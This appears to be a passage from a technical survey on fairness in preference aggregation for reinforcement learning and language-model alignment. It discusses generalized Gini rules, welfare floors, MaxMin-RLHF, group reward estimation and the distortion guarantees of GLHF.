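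*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless recommends the ex ante method for generalized Gini rules, arguing that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness. In the three-response example, with weights of ⅔ and ⅓, the compromise scores 0.4 and each of the other responses scores ⅓, so maximising expected welfare selects the compromise. The ex ante method applies the weights to each person's average utility, so it selects alternating between the other two responses, which scores 0.5 even though each response is as unequal as possible. Calling only the ex ante method fair assumes that fairness depends on these averages.

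### Protecting people with extra weight

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how far a weighted sum can go towards protecting the worst off. The planner maximises the weighted total of people's welfare, subject to a floor bₙ for each person. The resulting optimum also maximises a sum without floors,

(w₁ + η₁)U₁ + … + (w_N + η_N)U_N

where Uₙ is person n's average welfare over the deployment, wₙ is their original weight and the extra weight ηₙ is zero unless the floor is holding them up. If every floor is set at the highest level that everybody can reach together, the planner gets the maximin value and uses the weighted total to choose among the policies that achieve it.

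This is compatible with the impossibility result, because the extra weights depend on the available options. In the three-response example, maximin over averages corresponds to equal weights. If the first response is worth (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the best policy gives it a third of the time and the second response two thirds of the time, so that each user averages ⅔. The matching weights are then 1 for the first user and 2 for the second. The weighted sum is the same for the first response, the second response and every mixture of the two, so it still doesn't rank policies as the planner does. We have to solve the maximin problem to find the weights, and we then learn from them only that our solution is one of the policies that maximize this sum.

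Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. The language-model dataset, Community Alignment, covers 2,387 annotators who each made at least 20 comparisons. Without floors, some annotators did worse than they would have with random choices, whether the rule was the utilitarian optimum, pooled RLHF or picking a random annotator. With floors, nobody's estimated welfare fell below the chosen level, but average welfare declined as the floor rose. Most of this drop came from accommodating a small number of annotators.

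It is uncertain whether those annotators really have such unusual interests. The linear model correctly predicted 74.5 per cent of held-out choices in the Community Alignment data and 60.1 per cent in the trolley problems, where guessing would get half right. A rule that gives priority to whoever has the lowest estimated welfare will tend to favour people whose preferences the model has estimated badly. A utilitarian average is less affected because individual errors partly cancel.

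### Training for the worst-served group

Most work on language models aggregates preferences across groups rather than individuals, because each group provides more data. An early example is MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024. It infers groups from annotators' choices, learns a reward function for each, and trains the model to raise the lowest expected reward among the groups.

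Later work has focused on estimating small groups' rewards. A reward model trained on everyone's data mostly learns what the majority wants, so *PAFO* (2026) first trains on the full dataset and then continues on the minority's data to produce a separate model for that group. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) uses traits that groups share to improve the estimates when one group supplies much less data, and reports beating earlier methods in almost all of its language experiments. According to *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the way a popular training algorithm rescales rewards can also push a model towards majority preferences.

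Other researchers vary how the groups' rewards are combined. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several rules on multiple-choice questions. A rule that adjusts how it combines the rewards during training had the highest fairness indices and competitive scores for the worst-served group. *APPA* (2026) uses the same kind of rule and measures success by the mean and the minimum of the groups' scores, which run from 0 to 1. It averages each group's score over all questions before taking the minimum, so a model that served one group perfectly on half the questions and the other group perfectly on the rest would score the same as one that served both groups moderately well on every question.

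Generalized Gini and concave rules are more common in other areas of reinforcement learning. *LEMUR* (2026) trains a simulated running robot from the preferences of two teachers and evaluates the result with a generalized Gini score that gives the worse-off teacher twice the weight of the other. The score averaged 4,886 across five runs, with a standard deviation of 412, well above that of the comparison method, but the training didn't optimise for it. *FairDICE* (2025) does train for concave welfare, using recorded data and the Atkinson family. In small test environments, its policies matched those of a weighted sum whose weights it found during training, as expected, because the optimum of a concave rule also maximises some weighted sum of the averages.

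*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the clearest numbers for groups with different preferences. Its algorithm, GLHF, learns from one comparison per user and can respond differently to members of different groups, which may overlap. A group's *distortion* is the average utility its members would get from the best fixed mixture of responses, divided by the average utility they actually get. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under a leading method that treats everyone alike.

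GLHF protects every group, but it doesn't give priority to the worst off. Suppose the best available mixture would give one group an average of 0.2 and another group 0.9, but they actually get 0.2 and 0.6. The first group has a distortion of 1, which counts as no loss, while the second has a distortion of 1.5. An algorithm that reduces the worst distortion will favor the second group, which is much better off, even if this somewhat lowers the first group's average. Distortion is a sensible target given the data, because we can't learn much about how well off anyone is from one comparison per user.
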